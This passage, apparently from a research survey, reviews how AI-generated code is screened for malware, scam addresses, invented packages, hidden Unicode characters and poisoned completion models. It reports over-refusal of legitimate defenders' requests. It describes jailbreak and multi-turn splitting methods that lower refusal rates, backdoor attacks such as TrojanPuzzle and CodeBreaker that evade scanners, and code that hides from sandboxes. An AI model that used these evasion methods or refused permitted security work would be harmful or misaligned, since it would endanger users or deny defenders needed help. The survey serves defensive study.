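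Chennabasappa and colleagues mention that Invariant Labs also applies Semgrep to generated code. HeimdaLLM has a narrower scope and checks a language model's SQL queries against rules about which data the user may access. This check could stop a visitor from reading another user's email address even when the query is parameterised, whereas a search for injection flaws would not.

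## How is generated code checked for deliberately harmful content?

Some users ask a language model for deliberately harmful code, such as a program that steals passwords or locks other people's files. Others ask for something ordinary and receive code in which a third party has planted something harmful. A screen that works when the user is the attacker may be useless when the user is the victim.

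Vulnerability scanners are poorly suited to finding deliberately harmful code because they look for mistakes. A program that encrypts every file on a victim's disk may contain no mistakes, and it may use the same functions as a backup tool. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found that malicious and harmless packages call the same operating-system functions, so a detector has to distinguish what code can do from what it is meant to do. Sometimes the purpose can't be determined from the code. A program that tries thousands of passwords on a server could belong to an attacker or to a tester hired by the server's owner.

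### Asking models for malware

Most of the evidence on the first case comes from tests of whether models refuse. In *RMCBench* (2024), Chen, Ning and colleagues sent 11 language models 473 requests for malicious code. They based the requests on malware collected from GitHub and varied how openly they stated each request's purpose.

| Request | Number of prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
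| Uses a malicious keyword, such as "flood attack" | 80 | 60.80% |
| Describes what the program does, without such keywords | 102 | 28.43% |
| Puts such a description inside a jailbreak template | 100 | 36.18% |
| Asks the model to complete malicious code | 100 | 15.36% |
| Asks the model to translate malicious code into another programming language | 91 | 7.29% |

The models seem to have reacted largely to vocabulary, since replacing "flood attack" with an explanation of a flood attack halved the refusals. On average, the models refused the jailbreak prompts more often than the plain descriptions, although Chen and colleagues say that jailbreak templates lowered refusal rates. The templates came from a public website, and some models had probably learned to refuse them.

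*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for coding agents, which can run code as well as write it. Some agents rejected dangerous code more often when the prompt urged them to run it.

Results from RMCBench and RedCode appear to conflict on whether models refuse harmful requests more often in code or in plain language. In RMCBench, models refused malicious code less often than malicious descriptions. In one part of RedCode, which used 4,050 prompts asking for risky actions, agents refused code more often than plain language. I think models refused more often when the danger was easier to see. The RedCode snippets name sensitive system files, and many RMCBench descriptions name the malware.

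Another part of RedCode has 160 prompts, each with the opening line of a function and a detailed comment describing the malware the function should implement. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of them, and 11.3% when it could test and revise its code as an agent. Claude Opus refused almost all in both settings. These are 2024 models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Later tests made the requests harder to recognise. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) tested 29 models on 320 malicious requirements. The average refusal rate fell from 60.93% for the plain requirements to 39.92% after they were rewritten with 11 jailbreak methods, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of 13 collections of such requests. Another collection, MOCHA, splits a malicious program into innocent-looking requests over several turns, which lowered one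 model's refusal rate by 54.1 percentage points. A filter that checks each answer separately can also miss such a program.

Models that comply with a harmful request don't always produce working malicious code. JAWS-Bench tested seven models as coding agents, using RMCBench's descriptions. Young and Moody report that the agents accepted 61% of the attacks, but only 27% produced code that ran from start to finish.

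### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

Some prompt collections mix requests for a program with requests for information, such as an explanation of how ransomware spreads. In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, 13 coding models refused requests for programs less often than matching requests for information, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model's overall refusal rate can therefore depend on the mix of prompts. For example, a model that refuses 95% of requests for information and 45% of requests for programs would refuse 85% of all prompts if four fifths asked for information, but 55% if four fifths asked for programs.

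Young (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, used several language models as judges to separate requests for malicious programs from requests for harmful security knowledge. The resulting collection has 4,748 requests of the first kind and 1,923 of the second.

Measuring how well such judges agree is harder than it looks. A common statistic, kappa, corrects the observed agreement A for the agreement E that chance alone would produce:

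$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

Suppose two judges each label 98% of prompts as requests for programs. By chance they would agree on 96.08% of prompts (0.98² + 0.02²). If they actually agree on 97%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.23. Young found high agreement with low kappa in four collections where one label was much more common than the other, and recommends reporting both measures. None of the 13 collections in Young and Moody's review reported such a kappa for its refusal labels.

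### Recognising malicious output

If a model doesn't refuse a harmful request, the next defence is to filter its output. Guo and colleagues tested antivirus software for this purpose by submitting the generated malware to VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many commercial products. VirusTotal flagged at most 5.6% of any model's answers. The highest rate was for the GPT-4 agent, with 9 of its 160 programs flagged, although an LLM judge had rated about 107 of them as complete.

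The low rate may mean, as Guo and colleagues believe, that models write much less dangerous malware than people do. It may also reflect weak detection, because antivirus products rely heavily on recognising files they have seen before, and a newly written program matches none of them. The test can't show how much each explanation contributes to the low rate.

Models can have trouble recognising harmful content in code, even code they wrote. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) had models write harmful text, such as dangerous instructions rather than malware, as entries in a Python data structure. They then asked each model to judge its own answers, first as code and then as text extracted from the code. The table shows the share judged harmful, with GPT-4's verdict as the reference.

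| Model | GPT-4's verdict | Own verdict on the code | Own verdict on the extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 40% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 86% | 72% | 86% |
| Claude 2 | 86% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 74% | 12% | 40% |
| CodeLlama, 70 billion | 86% | 98% | 6% |

With GPT-4's judgments as the reference, GPT-3.5 recognised fewer than half of its harmful answers as code. CodeLlama made errors in both directions, flagging nearly all the code because every answer contained sensitive words, but often declining to judge the extracted text.

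For most of these models, a filter would have worked better if it had extracted the text in a program and checked it separately. This wouldn't help with malware, where the harm comes from what the program does.

Commercial guards also have trouble with code. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on insecure code, which is a different target from malware. Azure Content Safety flagged nothing. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had a recall of 31.3% and a false-positive rate of 27.5% when it saw only the user's request, and 71.1% and 60.0% when it also saw the model's answer. If 5% of conversations were bad, about 6% of its alarms with the answer included would be correct, compared with 5% for conversations chosen at random. LLM Guard, also shown the answer, had a recall of 29.7% but a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so about 38% of its alarms would be correct under the same assumption.

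### Refusing the defenders

Defenders of computer systems ask for much of the same code as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams defend networks. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, and rates ranged from 6.6% for an open model to 19.5% for one its developer designed with a focus on safety. The models themselves made these refusals, so the rate for a separate cyber classifier could be higher or lower.

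Prompts with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for similar prompts without them. The study calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but it can't account for most of the refusals. If the two groups make up all the conversations, only about 120 contained such words, and they produced about 37 of the 291 refusals, so training the models to ignore these words would leave most of the refusals in place.

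*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) warns that blocking explanations along with malicious programs could harm security education and research. A filter could instead allow explanations of how an attack works but block finished tools. That would help students more than professional testers, who may need the tools.

### Addresses that belong to thieves

In the second case, the user has no bad intention for a filter to detect. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading platform that had no official interface for programs. ChatGPT's script used an interface run by scammers and sent them the private key to his wallet. Within 30 minutes of running it, he had lost about $2,500.

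The scammers had spread documentation for their interface on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reproduce scam addresses. They used language models to turn the text of known scam pages into ordinary programming requests. Four models from 2024 answered the requests, and three services that track malicious websites checked every address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged. The rate in everyday programming is probably lower, since all the requests came from scam pages.

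The team then selected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and gave them to seven newer ones. The rate of malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1. Because the requests were selected for having already produced malicious code, these figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate everyday risk.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate was mostly due to its content filter, which blocked 40.16% of the requests, compared with 1.74% for GPT-5's filter. Among the answers Gemini completed, 22.28% contained a malicious address, close to GPT-5's 24.69%. A quarter of the prompts mentioned a scam site, but GPT-5 also produced malicious code for about 21% of the prompts that did not, so the models were not merely copying addresses from the prompts.

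General-purpose guards missed most malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails flagged at most 0.7% for any model. A program that sends a payment request looks the same whether the address belongs to a bank or a thief, so a classifier that reads only the code has little evidence of intent. In a related problem, the RedCode agents were more likely to refuse to visit a website if its address contained a word such as "dangerous", which real criminals have no reason to include.

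Chen and colleagues also let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check each address before answering. This lowered its rate of malicious code from 50.04% to 29.41%. They recommend instead using software to extract every address from the code and look it up in a database of malicious sites.

The lookup would have caught every malicious program in the test, but only because the test used the same databases to label programs as malicious. It can't catch a scam that nobody has reported. The audit found 62 sites missing from a major list, whose maintainers later added them. An attacker could also have the program assemble the address from pieces when it runs, leaving no complete address to extract.

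### Packages that don't exist, and packages that do harm

Programs often rely on packages, ready-made code downloaded from a public registry, but models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that, on average, commercial models invented about 5.2% of the packages they named and open models about 21.7%. Rates for current models may be quite different.

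An invented package name normally causes only an error. But an attacker who notices that models often invent a particular name can register a malicious package under it. Checking names against the registry works only until then, because afterwards the package exists and passes the check.

Someone then has to examine the package. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on new packages in PyPI, the main Python package registry. Over 37 days it caught 92 malicious packages, or 42.59% of the total, and raised 81 false alarms. PyPI had abandoned an earlier scanner because it raised too many false alarms.

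The study considers this workload a perfect match for maintainers who can spend 20 minutes a week on false alarms. But maintainers have to check every alarm to find out which are false. With about 33 alarms a week, real and false combined, 20 minutes allows about 37 seconds for each.

Among the detectors for JavaScript packages, one that analyses how parts of the code connect had a recall of 77.45%. It tended to miss attacks confined to installation scripts, which contain few connections to analyse. An LLM-based detector, SocketAI, had low recall partly because its instructions told the model to challenge its own earlier verdicts, and it often talked itself out of correct ones. It also examined no more than 20 files per package, so an attacker could hide the harmful file deeper. An approach that gave the model retrieved evidence instead reached a recall of 93.82% and a precision of 98.24%,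 according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), however, summarises earlier comparisons in which language models often raised false alarms and gave different verdicts on the same code.

### Characters that reviewers can't see

Code can also look different on screen from what the computer reads. Some characters are invisible, and others reverse the direction of the text after them, which is useful in documents that mix English and Arabic. Many letters look nearly identical to letters in other alphabets. An attacker can use any of these to hide a change from a human reviewer.

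Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested whether such characters confuse GPT models. They altered between 20% and 100% of each program without changing its appearance, then asked the models whether the program matched its description. The models answered less accurately as the alterations increased.

The correct answer was always "yes", so a model that noticed the tampering and answered "no" would have been marked wrong. Many of the altered programs would no longer run, because keywords spelled backwards aren't valid code. A real attacker has to deceive the reviewer and keep the program working, which allows far fewer changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models misread altered code than of how often they would miss a hidden attack.

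A simple program can find these characters much more reliably than a language model can, because every character has a numeric code it can check. A filter can list any characters that are invisible or change the text's direction, and any name that mixes alphabets. The filter would catch the Cyrillic letters in the watermark triggers described earlier, most of which ONION missed. It would also flag some legitimate text, such as a message in Hebrew, so showing the characters to a reviewer makes more sense than deleting them.

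### Poisoned completion models

Third parties can also poison a code-completion model so that it suggests insecure code. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 studies, reports that defenders often respond by removing outliers from the training data.

Attackers have responded by making both the poisoned training data and the resulting code look normal. TrojanPuzzle, an attack that Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues published in 2024, hides its poisoned examples in comments and leaves out the most suspicious part of the insecure code. The model learns to fill in that part using words from the programmer's file. A search of the training data for the complete insecure line would find nothing, but a scanner could still find the line in the model's suggestion.

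CodeBreaker, another attack from 2024, targets that later check. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code until static analysers no longer flag it, then trains the model to suggest the rewritten version. The attacker has therefore already tested the suggested code against scanners similar to the one checking it. CleanGen, which removed the "pwned!" line in every test, doesn't depend on recognising a flaw, but it might keep a disguised line that a clean model would also rate as likely.

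### Running the code in isolation

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without harming the real computer. Guo and colleagues built one for the risky actions in RedCode, with a separate container holding the files, websites and running programs each test needed. After the agent finished, a script checked what had changed. For example, if the task was to delete the system's list of user accounts, the script checked whether the file was still there.

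This is more reliable than asking a language model whether the agent's record looks dangerous. But each script was written to look for a known harm. Someone testing an unfamiliar program doesn't know which harm to look for, so they have to record every file it touches and every address it contacts. Even then, uploading a folder might be theft or a backup the user asked for.

Planted code may also do nothing during the test. It could wait for a certain date, or check for signs of a sandbox before it acts. If it acts in a share p of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

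$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If code behaves harmfully in an average of one in 1,000 runs, 100 test runs have only about a 10% chance of showing the behavior at least once, and a 95% chance takes roughly 3,000 runs. More runs don't help if the harmful behavior depends on a condition that the sandbox never provides, such as next month's date or a wallet with money in it.

A sandbox run reveals just as little about a program that crashes early. The first version of the script that emptied the cryptocurrency wallet had syntax errors, so a sandbox would have recorded a failed run and no contact with the scammers. The victim went back to ChatGPT to debug the script until it worked.
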